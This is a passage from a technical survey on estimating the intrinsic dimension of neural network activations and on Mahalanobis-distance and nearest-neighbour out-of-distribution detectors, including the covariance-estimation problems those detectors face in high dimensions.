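The participation ratio and the stable rank need no threshold, and both equal *m* when *m* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. However, the largest eigenvalues dominate both measures. Raising a single eigenvalue from 10 to 100, with the other 511 unchanged, would cut the participation ratio from 13.3 to 3.7 and the stable rank from 11.0 to 2.0. The stable rank also depends on which matrix it is computed from. The figure of 11.0 is for the matrix of centred activation vectors, whose squared singular values are proportional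 to the eigenvalues. The stable rank of the covariance matrix uses squared eigenvalues and is 9.2.

All of these measures except the rank give almost no weight to the 483 low-variance directions, even though an offset of 1 along any of them is about 32 standard deviations.

### A curve that fills 512 principal components

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally, whether or not the set is flat. It can be far lower than any count of principal components. Take the curve

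$$h(t) = (\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \dots,\ \cos 256t,\ \sin 256t)$$

with *t* spread evenly from 0 to 2π. Each of the 512 entries has a variance of ½ and no two are correlated, so all 512 eigenvalues are equal. The rank, the participation ratio and the stable rank are all 512, and 95% of the variance takes 487 components. Yet the single number *t* fixes every entry, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

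Recovering that 1 from data requires a dense sample. The fastest entries complete a cycle every time *t* advances by 0.025, but a hundred random points are on average about 0.06 apart in *t*. Most neighbours would be so far apart along the curve that the points would look like a shapeless cloud. More generally, no finite set of points has a definite intrinsic dimension. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that a one-dimensional curve can pass through every point of any dataset if it bends sharply enough. Intrinsic dimension is a property of the distribution the points are drawn from, and estimating it requires assuming that the distribution is reasonably smooth at the distances between neighbours.

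### From neighbour counts to a dimension

The usual estimators rely on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours inside. On a flat sheet the number grows fourfold and in a solid block eightfold. In *m* dimensions the count grows as $r^m$, so

$$\frac{\text{count within } r_2}{\text{count within } r_1} \approx \left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^m$$

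Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turned this rule into an estimator that uses the distances themselves. Let $T_1, \dots, T_n$ be the distances from one point to its *n* nearest neighbours, in increasing order, and assume that the density is constant out to $T_n$. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. The *n* − 1 nearer neighbours are scattered evenly through a ball of radius $T_n$. Any one of them lies within a fraction *u* of that radius with probability $u^m$, which corresponds to a density of $m u^{m-1}$.
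2. With $u_i = T_i/T_n$, the logarithm of the likelihood of the observed distances is $\sum_i \left[\log m + (m-1)\log u_i\right]$, up to a constant.
3. Setting the derivative with respect to *m* to zero gives $(n-1)/m + \sum_i \log u_i = 0$.

Solving for *m* gives the maximum likelihood estimate:

$$\hat m = \left[\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\log\frac{T_n}{T_i}\right]^{-1}$$

Suppose a point's four nearest neighbours lie at distances 5, 7, 9 and 10. The three logarithms are log(10/5) = 0.69, log(10/7) = 0.36 and log(10/9) = 0.11. Their average is 0.385, so the estimate is 1/0.385, or about 2.6. Levina and Bickel also show that dividing by *n* − 2 instead of *n* − 1 removes the bias in large samples, which lowers the estimate here to 1.7. The gap between 2.6 and 1.7 shows how rough an estimate from one point is with so few neighbours. In practice, researchers use more neighbours, often 10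 to 20, and combine the estimates from thousands of points.

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) presents TwoNN, an estimator that uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, through their ratio $\mu = T_2/T_1$. By the same reasoning, this ratio exceeds a value *x* with probability $x^{-m}$, and the average of log μ is 1/*m*. The inverse of that average is therefore an estimate of *m*, but Facco and colleagues instead fit a straight line to the distribution of log μ, leaving out the largest tenth of the ratios because they can distort the fit. TwoNN needs the density to be constant only as far as the second neighbour, so curvature and uneven density affect the estimate less.

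Both methods work well on simple curved shapes. The standard test is the Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, for which PCA finds three components. TwoNN estimated 2.01 dimensions from 2,500 points, and Levina and Bickel estimated 2.1 from 1,000.

The estimate is high when a point's first and second neighbours are at nearly equal distances. If the average of log μ is 0.5, the estimated dimension is 2. If the average is 0.01, the second neighbour is typically only about 1% farther away than the first, and the estimate is 100. Anything that makes the two distances more nearly equal raises the estimate, even if the number of coordinates stays the same.

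### Noise, small samples and high dimensions

The estimates depend on the distance between neighbours. Facco and colleagues sampled 50,000 points from a flat sheet and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With subsets of about 1,000 points, neighbours were far apart compared with the noise, and the estimate stayed near 2. With more points, neighbours were closer together and the noise raised the estimate. They recommend repeating the calculation on smaller and smaller subsets and looking for a range of sizes where the estimate is stable. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) describes Gride, an extension that reaches larger scales without discarding data by comparing more distant neighbours.

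The spectrum with nine strong directions has the same ambiguity. If activations with this spectrum followed a Gaussian distribution, their intrinsic dimension would strictly be 512 because every direction has some variance, but no realistic sample would be dense enough to show it.

High dimensions cause a more stubborn error. Binnie and colleagues applied the maximum likelihood estimator to 5,000 random points from hypercubes of known dimension, choosing the settings that gave the best answer for each cube:

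| True dimension | Best estimate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10.1 |
| 17 | 15.4 |
| 24 | 20.2 |
| 70 | 43.2 |

One reason for the underestimates is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional cube lies near its boundary, where part of each point's neighbourhood is empty. Another is that 5,000 points are far too few to fill a small ball in 70 dimensions. DANCo, a method that also uses the angles between neighbours, still gave 69.6 for the last cube, partly because it corrects its estimate by comparison with simulated data of known dimension.

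Another option is to apply PCA separately to each small neighbourhood, but the estimate depends on the rule for deciding which eigenvalues count as large. For a curved 12-dimensional set in 72-dimensional space, Binnie and colleagues got exactly 12 with settings tuned to that set, but 23 with the settings that worked best across their whole collection. Researchers can't tune the settings this way for activations, because the true dimension is unknown.

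### Estimates that rise and then fall across layers

Early measurements found that the activations of trained networks use few dimensions. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, estimated 19 dimensions for the 512-wide activations of a ResNet and 16 for those of a face-recognition network. They also trained a second network to compress the ResNet activations to 19 numbers. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell from 83.4% to 77.0%, so the compression kept most, but not all, of the useful information.

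The best-known study, *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019), applied TwoNN layer by layer to 14 networks trained on ImageNet, using 500 images from each of the seven largest classes. In the VGG and ResNet families, the estimated dimension rose to a peak of 100 to 120 between a fifth and two fifths of the way through the network, then fell steadily. The last hidden layer has 512 to 4,096 units, depending on the network. In a separate calculation for that layer, using about 2,000 training images from all classes, the estimate ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for the older AlexNet. Networks with lower estimates in this layer tended to make fewer errors on test images, with a correlation of 0.94.

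Several controls suggested that training produced the pattern. In an untrained VGG-16, the estimate hardly changed with depth. In a small network trained on MNIST digits with shuffled labels, which it could only memorize, the estimate rose in the later layers instead of falling.

PCA needed about 200 components to capture 90% of the variance in the last hidden layer of VGG-16, whereas TwoNN estimated about 18 dimensions for the same activations. The PCA spectrum also had no clear gap to indicate how many components to keep. Ansuini and colleagues then generated Gaussian data with the same covariance matrix and found that TwoNN gave an estimate about a hundred times higher. They concluded that the activations lie on a curved surface, but separate clusters could have a similar effect. The means of a thousand classes can spread over 999 directions even if the points within each class vary in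 only a few. In either case, 18 would be a poor choice for the number of PCA components, since keeping only that many would discard more than a tenth of the variance.

Konz and Mazurowski (2024) found the same rise and fall in *Pre-processing and Compression*. They trained six networks on two-class tasks from 11 image collections and estimated dimension using the maximum likelihood estimator with 20 neighbours. The peak estimate averaged 39 for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, 26 for SVHN and 14 for MNIST. The peak came a little past the middle of the network for everyday images and about a third of the way through for medical ones. Across collections, the peak estimate was roughly double the estimate for the raw images.

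That doubling is odd because a layer computes its activations from the image alone, so it is hard to see where additional coordinates could come from. Ansuini and colleagues offered an explanation based on brightness. They added a random amount of brightness to each MNIST image, the same for all its pixels, which greatly stretched the data along one direction. The estimated dimension of the images dropped from about 13 to 3. A network trained on these images still classified about 98% correctly, and its estimates rose in the early layers, as they had in the large networks but not in the same small network trained on ordinary MNIST. Cagnetta and colleagues give a similar account, in which one greatly stretched coordinate hides the others until the network shrinks it. In both accounts, the hidden coordinates are present from the start, and the estimate rises because it was too low at the input.

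### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) proved in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that no Lipschitz function can raise the intrinsic dimension. A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant *L* such that it never stretches the distance between two points by more than a factor of *L*. Once training has fixed the weights, linear and convolutional layers, ReLU, pooling and the usual normalisation steps are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. Self-attention, the operation that combines words in a language model, is Lipschitz as long as the inputs are bounded.

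The proof again uses the probability inside small balls. Suppose the input distribution has dimension *m* around a point *x*, so that a ball of radius ρ around *x* holds a probability of roughly $\rho^m$. The layer sends every point of that ball to within *L*ρ of the output *y*, so the ball of radius *L*ρ around *y* must hold at least as much probability. If the output distribution had a higher dimension *m*′, this output ball would hold roughly $(L\rho)^{m'}$, which is smaller than $\rho^m$ once ρ is small enough. For example, with *L* = 10, *m* = 1 and *m*′ = 2, it would hold roughly 100ρ², which is less than ρ for any radius below 0.01. This contradiction shows that *m*′ cannot exceed *m*. A larger *L* only makes the contradiction appear at a smaller radius.

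Researchers had long known that the estimates were too low, and Ansuini and colleagues themselves advised treating any value above about 20 as a lower bound. The estimates can also rank layers incorrectly, because they aren't too low by a similar proportion in every layer. They rise where the theorem shows that the true dimension can only stay the same or fall. Treating each class as a separate surface doesn't fix this, because the theorem applies to each surface on its own, and Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates for single ImageNet classes also rose.

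They also used simulations to measure the size of the error. For each of a range of known dimensions, they drew 20 datasets of 5,000 points from a solid ball and applied both TwoNN and the maximum likelihood estimator. Both estimates fell further below the true dimension as it grew, and changing the number of neighbours did not fix this. They then held the true dimension at 50 and placed the ball in spaces with more and more dimensions. The estimates stayed too low but hardly changed, so the error depends on the true dimension, not the width of the layer.

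How much of the older work this overturns depends on what that work was trying to measure. The theorem concerns balls of vanishing size. Facco and colleagues had argued that this limit is often irrelevant in practice, and that a useful estimate should count the directions in which the data vary noticeably at a chosen scale. A network can raise that number by shrinking a dominant brightness direction. The strict definition also gives odd results for language models. Schulte and Rügamer show that the strict dimension of a language model's activations is exactly zero at every layer, because there are only countably many possible prompts. The rising estimates may therefore describe something real at a finite scale, but many papers were wrong to interpret them as approximations of the minimum number of coordinates.

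### What the estimates respond to

Schulte and Rügamer next looked for what drives the estimates, starting with the neighbour distances in three language models. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards one and raised the estimates. Layer width was the same at every layer, so it could not be the cause, and the average angle between vectors barely changed. The vectors grew longer as the neighbour distances increased, and they consider length a likely driver. But length alone cannot explain the rise, since doubling every vector doubles all the distances and leaves their ratios unchanged. In convolutional networks, the vectors tended to get shorter with depth, yet the estimates still rose and fell.

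The spread of variance across directions matched the estimates better. To measure it, divide each eigenvalue by the total, so that $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$, and compute the von Neumann entropy:

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy is zero when all the variance lies in one direction and highest when every direction has the same share. Its exponential, like the participation ratio, can be read as a number of directions. For the spectrum with nine strong directions, it is about 17. A related measure, the effective rank, uses singular values instead of eigenvalues, which gives the weak directions much more weight and raises the result to about 87. Schulte and Rügamer found that the entropy rose and fell with the dimension estimates in language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers. Unlike intrinsic dimension, the entropy can rise from one layer to the next, because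 a layer can spread the variance more evenly without adding coordinates.

This evidence is a resemblance between curves, and an older control fits poorly with it. Ansuini and colleagues counted the components needed to explain 90% of the variance in VGG-16 and found that the profile across layers looked much the same before and after training, whereas the TwoNN profile changed from flat to humped. The entropy summarizes the spectrum differently and might not show the same pattern. But if the spread of variance really drives the estimates, that spread should change with training too.

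The estimates still have some use as descriptive statistics. Low last-layer estimates correlate with low test error regardless of what the estimates measure, although this correlation was observed in just 14 networks from three families. Schulte and Rügamer recommend reporting entropy alongside the estimates. They also propose a minimum test for any future estimator: its values must not rise from one layer of a Lipschitz network to the next.

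## Fitting a density to activations, and why high dimension makes it hard

The activation vectors of a trained classifier form clusters, roughly one per class, so a natural density model centers a Gaussian on each class mean. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced the best-known detector of this kind. It works on an already trained network and needs only the class means and one covariance matrix, but that matrix is hard to estimate well when the activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

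### The Mahalanobis detector

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and record each activation vector and its class.
2. Average the vectors of each class *c* to get the class mean $\mu_c$.
3. Compute the within-class covariance matrix, here written Σ, which all classes share.
4. For a new input with activation vector *h*, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean. The smallest one is the anomaly score:

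$$D^2(h) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

All the Gaussians have the same shape, so a larger distance to a class mean always means a lower density under that class's Gaussian.

Lee and colleagues tested the score on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN digits as OOD inputs. The AUROC was 93.9%, against 89.9% for the softmax baseline, and the FPR95 fell from 67.5% to 45.5%. Two refinements raised the AUROC to 99.1%. One moves each image slightly towards the nearest class before scoring it, and the other combines scores from several layers. But they tuned these refinements on 1,000 SVHN images, and a real user would not know in advance what the OOD inputs look like. When they tuned on deliberately altered CIFAR-10 images instead, the AUROC was 95.5%.

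The detector remains a common starting point, and *MahaVar* is one of the 2026 methods that build on it.

### Why a softmax classifier suggests Gaussian classes

Lee and colleagues justify the model by showing that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead exactly to a softmax classifier. Expanding the square in the logarithm of one class's density gives

$$\log p(h \mid c) = \mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c - \tfrac{1}{2}h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h + \text{constant}$$

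Let $\beta_c$ be the share of inputs that belong to class *c*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class *c* given *h* is $\beta_c\,p(h \mid c)$ divided by the sum of the same product over all classes. The term $-\tfrac{1}{2}h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h$ and the constant are equal for every class, so they cancel. What remains is a softmax over logits that are linear in *h*, with

$$w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\beta_c$$

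If each class had its own covariance matrix, the quadratic terms would differ and the logits would no longer be linear, so the shared covariance suits a network whose final layer is linear.

The argument does not work in reverse, because a softmax classifier specifies only the probability of each class given *h*. We can combine those probabilities with any overall density *p(h)* by setting $p(h \mid c) = p(c \mid h)\,p(h)/p(c)$. For example, if two equally common classes in one dimension have bell curves of variance 1 centred on −1 and 1, the probability of the right-hand class is $1/(1+e^{-2h})$. The same formula is exactly right for data spread evenly between −3 and 3 with labels drawn from those probabilities, although neither class then has a bell curve. The cancelled term also matters most for anomaly detection, since it makes the density fall as *h* moves away from all the classes.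 Lee and colleagues therefore claim only that the activations "might" be Gaussian.

The evidence is mostly against modelling the classes as Gaussians with a shared covariance. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a standard normality test to the activation vectors of each class, and the test rejected the Gaussian model. With thousands of vectors, such a test can reject the model for even slight departures from normality, so the result does not show how bad the fit is. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, object to the shared covariance in particular. The final layer computes inner products, so its decisions depend largely on the angle of the activation vector. In an MNIST network with a two-dimensional last hidden layer, the classes stretched outwards from the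 centre like spokes, and no single covariance matrix can describe the shape of them all.

Kamoi and Kobayashi then discarded the class labels and fitted one Gaussian to all the activations. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was again 93.9%. The detector can therefore work well even when its model of the classes is wrong, and the softmax derivation does not explain why it works.

### Other density models

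Other models make weaker assumptions about the shape of the data but usually need more parameters or more data. The parameter counts below are for ten classes at width 512, where a mean has 512 entries and a covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries.

| Model | Assumption | Numbers to fit | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian classes, shared covariance | All classes have the same Gaussian shape | 136,448 | Many times 512 vectors in total |
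| Gaussian classes, separate covariances | Each class is Gaussian | 1,318,400 | Many times 512 vectors per class |
| Gaussian mixture, *M* components | The vectors form *M* Gaussian groups | about 131,841 × *M* | Many times 512 vectors per group |
| Kernel density | The density is smooth at the scale of the bandwidth | 1, plus all stored vectors | Grows exponentially with dimension |
| Nearest neighbours | The density is nearly constant among close neighbours | 1, plus all stored vectors | Grows exponentially with dimension |
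| Normalizing flow | An invertible network can turn the vectors into a Gaussian | 394,240 for one small layer | No simple rule |

Fitting a Gaussian mixture doesn't require class labels, so the mixture can split a class into two groups if, say, front and side views of cars form separate clusters. The fitting procedure must estimate group membership along with the means and covariances, and it can converge to a poor solution.

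A kernel density estimate puts a bump on every training vector and averages the bumps. With a Gaussian bump of bandwidth σ, each training vector $h_i$ contributes an amount proportional to $\exp(-\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2/\sigma^2)$. In high dimension, σ is hard to choose. If the 512 entries of each vector were independent with variance 1, two vectors would typically be about 32 apart. A bandwidth of 1 would then give contributions of around $10^{-445}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. A much wider bandwidth avoids this but blurs the shape of the data.

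A normalizing flow trains an invertible network *f* that maps activation vectors to a standard Gaussian. Its density is

$$\log p(h) = \log \mathcal{N}(f(h)) + \log\left|\det J(h)\right|$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the standard Gaussian density, *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *f*, and its determinant measures how much *f* stretches volume near *h*. A common type of layer uses half of the entries to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. At width 512, with one hidden layer of 512 units doing the computation, a single such layer has 394,240 parameters, and a flow stacks several. Flows can represent curved shapes that Gaussians cannot, but low-dimensional data are awkward for them. If the activations lie on a thin sheet, the flow can keep raising their density by modelling an ever thinner sheet, so the fitted density depends heavily on when training stops.

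### Small eigenvalues cause the largest errors

At width *d*, the squared Mahalanobis distance has one term for each principal component of Σ, again with deviations $t_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$D^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) treats each term as a one-dimensional Mahalanobis distance. For ordinary inputs, each term averages 1 and the sum averages *d*, so a direction with very little variance contributes as much to the average sum as the direction with the most.

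Dividing by the variance magnifies errors in the smallest eigenvalues. If a strong direction has variance 10 and a faint one has variance 0.001, a deviation of 3 in the strong direction and one of 0.03 in the faint direction each contribute 0.9. If both variances are underestimated by 0.0005, the faint direction's contribution doubles to 1.8, while the strong direction's barely changes.

Estimation from a finite sample also makes the smallest eigenvalues too small. PCA searches for the directions in which the sample varies most and least, and in some directions the sample will by chance vary less than the population does. Gavish, Talmon and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension*, use a classical result on the size of this effect. Suppose that the true variance is 1 in every direction, and that *n* is the number of training vectors. For large *n*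 and *d*, the estimated eigenvalues spread out between

$$\left(1-\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2$$

If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the variances estimated from 5,000 vectors at width 512 range from 0.46 to 1.74. With 600 vectors they range from about 0.006 to 3.7, so the squared Mahalanobis distance overweights a deviation along the direction with the smallest estimated variance by a factor of roughly 170. The same error occurs with other covariance matrices, because we can rescale the space to make all the true variances equal without changing any Mahalanobis distance.

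A detector that ignores the low-variance directions to avoid these errors may lose useful information. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that SVHN activations varied more than CIFAR-10 activations even along components where CIFAR-10 activations had little variance, so the directions that are hardest to estimate can also help distinguish the two datasets.

### Too many parameters, too few images

A covariance matrix is symmetric, so at width *d* it has *d*(*d* + 1)/2 distinct entries. That is 131,328 entries at width 512 and 2,098,176 at width 2,048, the width of the last hidden layer in ResNet-50. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training images each, so fitting a separate covariance matrix to each class at width 2,048 would require estimating about two million numbers from 1,300 vectors. Those vectors vary in at most 1,299 directions around their mean, so the estimated variance is zero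 in at least 749 directions.

Even when every estimated variance is above zero, new ordinary inputs appear farther away than they are. If the vectors are Gaussian and their mean is known, an exact formula gives the size of this inflation. Its derivation uses the chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of the squares of ν independent standard Gaussian variables.

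1. Rescale the space so that the true covariance matrix is the identity. A new ordinary vector *z* then has *d* independent entries with variance 1, and its true squared distance averages *d*.
2. Let *S* be the sum of $z_i z_i^{\top}$ over the *n* training vectors, so that the estimated covariance matrix is *S*/*n*. The estimated squared distance is $n\,z^{\top}S^{-1}z$. Because *z* is independent of the training vectors, this averages *n* times the expected sum of the diagonal entries of $S^{-1}$. By symmetry, all *d* diagonal entries have the same expectation.
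3. Consider the first diagonal entry of $S^{-1}$. Its reciprocal is the sum of squares left over when we predict the first coordinate of the training vectors as well as possible from the other *d* − 1 coordinates. The prediction uses up *d* − 1 degrees of freedom, so the leftover follows a chi-squared distribution with ν = *n* − *d* + 1.
4. The reciprocal of a chi-squared variable averages 1/(ν − 2), which here is 1/(*n* − *d* − 1).

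Multiplying these together gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat D^2\right] = d \cdot \frac{n}{n-d-1}$$

The fraction is the inflation factor. The last column of the table below gives the smallest estimated eigenvalue, computed from the spread formula, as a share of the true variance.

| Training vectors *n* | Dimension *d* | Inflation | Smallest estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 512 | 1.11 | 46% |
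| 600 | 512 | 6.9 | 0.6% |
| 600 | 29 | 1.05 | 61% |

Estimating the mean as well makes little difference. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (Guillot, Godichon-Baggioni and colleagues, 2026) gives the full distribution for that case, and its average is 7.0, compared with 6.9 in the table. The last row of the table shows why reducing the dimension is a popular remedy.

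Inflation does not affect the training vectors, whose squared distances average exactly *d* because the covariance matrix is computed from those same vectors. With 600 training vectors at width 512, the average squared distance is 512 for the training vectors and about 3,530 for new ordinary vectors. A threshold set on the training vectors' distances would therefore flag nearly every new ordinary input.

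Errors in the estimated variances distort the ranking of inputs because they differ between directions. If they multiplied every score by the same factor, the ranking, and hence the AUROC, would not change. An ordinary input that happens to deviate along a direction whose variance is underestimated gets a very high score, and this random variation can hide the smaller but real deviation of an unusual input.

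### When the covariance matrix has no inverse

When a direction has an estimated variance of zero, the covariance matrix is singular and has no inverse. The usual workaround is the pseudoinverse, which in practice drops every direction whose eigenvalue is below some tolerance, because rounding errors make the zero eigenvalues slightly nonzero.

Choosing a tolerance implicitly sets the number of dimensions kept. The invented spectrum from earlier has nine eigenvalues of 10, twenty of 1 and 483 of 0.001. A tolerance of one millionth of the largest eigenvalue keeps all 512 directions, while a tolerance of one thousandth keeps 29. A deviation of 1 along one of the 483 low-variance directions adds 1,000 to the squared distance under the first tolerance and nothing under the second. Two implementations of the Mahalanobis distance can therefore give very different scores on the same activations.

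Shrinkage keeps all directions but raises the smallest variances. It mixes the estimated covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix *I*:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

Here α lies between 0 and 1, and the trace divided by *d* is the average eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue moves a fraction α of the way towards that average, so none remains at zero. Shrinkage also makes the detector less sensitive. In the invented spectrum the average eigenvalue is 0.216, and with α = 0.1 the variances along the faint directions rise from 0.001 to 0.022. A deviation of 1 along one of these directions is then about 7 standard deviations instead of 32.

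Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much the covariance estimate matters. They trained RoBERTa, a language network of width 768, to recognise what a chatbot user wants, using five example sentences for each of 12 intents. The detector had to flag requests that matched none of the 12. Its AUROC was 85.0% when the covariance matrix was estimated from the 60 training sentences, and 98.9% when it was estimated from about 30,000 sentences with the same network. The network's activations already separated the unusual requests, but the detector could not use that separation when the covariance estimate was poor.

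Talur and colleagues' results suggest that the singular matrix they blame is only part of the cause. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 sentences, but a covariance matrix estimated from 400 vectors at width 768 is still singular. The activations probably vary mainly in far fewer than 400 directions, so 400 sentences were enough to cover them.

Shrinkage recovered much of the loss without extra data. These are the AUROC values in percent for four collections of requests, each with five examples per intent:

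| Collection | Training sentences | Pseudoinverse | Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | Softmax baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 15 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 93.0 |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 25 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 60 | 85.1 | 94.4 | 92.1 |
| CLINC150, 150 intents | 750 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 94.1 |

The gain almost disappeared with 750 sentences, and there was none with ten examples per intent on CLINC150. Setting every covariance to zero and keeping only the variances of the 768 entries worked about as well as shrinkage in most of these tests. With so few examples, the estimated covariances may be mostly noise.

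The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses α by minimising the expected squared error of the covariance matrix. Its results were nearly identical to those with α = 0.1. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) uses this method with Lee and colleagues' class means and shared covariance in an object detector. But the Mahalanobis distance depends on the inverse of the covariance matrix, and the α that is best for the matrix may not be best for its inverse.

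Gavish and colleagues minimise the error in the inverse instead. They assume that the data have signal variance in a few directions and noise of variance 1 in every direction. In the best solution, estimated eigenvalues below the upper edge of the noise, $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$, contribute nothing to the distance. Larger eigenvalues contribute after a downward correction, because they overestimate the true variances. For example, a direction with signal variance 2 and noise variance 1 has a true variance of 3, but with 600 vectors at width 512 it appears as about 4.3. This method also chooses a dimension, but it bases the cutoff on a model of the noise instead of an arbitrary tolerance. It treats the low-variance directions as pure noise and ignores deviations along them, but a detector may need those deviations to recognise an unusual input.

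Other estimators reduce the effect of outliers in the training data, for example by fitting the covariance matrix to the most compact subset of the vectors. They do not help when data is scarce, and can make the shortage worse because they use fewer of the vectors.

### Nearest neighbours need no covariance matrix

Sun and colleagues avoid the inverse altogether. They rescale every activation vector to length one and score a new input by its distance *r* to its *q*-th nearest training vector. (Most papers write *k* for this count, which here is the retained dimension.) They used *q* = 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. If the data have dimension *m* near the input, the corresponding density estimate is

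$$\hat p(h) = \frac{q}{n\,c\,r^m}$$

where $c\,r^m$ is the volume of the ball that just reaches the *q*-th neighbour.

This density estimate is nearly useless in high dimension. Sun and colleagues cite an error rate that includes the term $(q/n)^{1/m}$. With *n* = 50,000 training vectors, *q* = 50 and *m* = 511, this term is 0.99, so the data have barely reduced it from 1. If the activations effectively had only ten dimensions, it would be 0.5.

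A detector only needs to rank inputs, however. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \hat p(h) = \text{constant} - m\log r$$

If *m* is the same everywhere, a larger *r* means a lower density, so the detector can rank inputs by *r* without knowing *m*.

Detection needed far less data than the error rate suggests. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the neighbour distance had an average AUROC over four OOD collections of 84.4% with all the training images and 84.6% with a random 1% of them. The Mahalanobis distance reached only 55.5% on the same network, little better than guessing. A poor fit between the Gaussian model and the activations is a more plausible cause than sampling error. Sampling error is unlikely because, with 1.28 million vectors at width 2,048, the inflation factor for a shared covariance matrix is 1.002, and the estimated variances should be within about 8% of the true ones. The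 comparison also does not isolate the effect of the density model, because rescaling the activations to length one greatly improves the neighbour distance by itself.

The ranking argument fails if the dimension varies from place to place. Suppose that two inputs each have 1% of the training vectors within their *q*-th neighbour distance:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the *q*-th neighbour | 0.6 | 0.5 |
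| Local dimension | 2 | 10 |
| Expected share of training data within 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.0000001% |

The last row follows from the rule that the share of the data within a radius grows as the radius to the power *m*. A is more unusual by neighbour distance, but B is more unusual by the amount of data within 0.1, by a factor of more than 100,000. Both rankings can be valid because they describe the data at different scales, but only the amount of data within 0.1 reflects the difference in dimension. Neighbour distance could therefore give systematically different scores to classes whose activations vary in more ways.

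*Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by estimating the local dimension around each point. If *F(r)* is the probability of finding data within distance *r* of a point, the local dimension there is the limit of $r\,F'(r)/F(r)$ as *r* shrinks to zero. For $F(r) = r^m$ this is *m*. The paper's score uses the estimated dimensions to convert distances into densities, then compares the density at a point with the density at its neighbours. On more than 800 synthetic and real datasets, it outperformed the plain neighbour distance and the local outlier factor, an older score that makes a similar comparison without using the dimension. The advantage was largest where the local dimension varied most. These were tests of outlier detection in general, and estimates of local dimension become unreliable when the dimension is high, so the advantage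 may be smaller for network activations.

### Unstable estimates in ResNet activations

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, studied estimation error first in simulations and then in real networks. They drew 5,000 training vectors from a Gaussian with 2,000 independent entries of variance 1, numbers that roughly match one CIFAR-10 class in a ResNet-101. New ordinary vectors lie about 45 from the mean under the true covariance matrix, but the inflation formula predicts about 58 under the estimated one. Maciejewski and colleagues concluded from the simulated distances that an unusual input would have to lie more than 62 from the mean to stand out. With 20,000 training vectors, this threshold fell to 50.

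They then shifted a second set of vectors by 8 to represent OOD inputs. With 5,000 training vectors, the distances of the shifted and ordinary vectors overlapped almost completely, and with 50,000 they separated better. A shift of 32 was easy to detect despite the estimation error. In a related test with two classes of 1,000 training vectors each, the shared-covariance detector had an AUROC of about 50%, while the local outlier factor exceeded 80%. This is an extreme case, because 2,000 vectors scattered around two class means vary in at most 1,998 directions, so the covariance matrix is singular.

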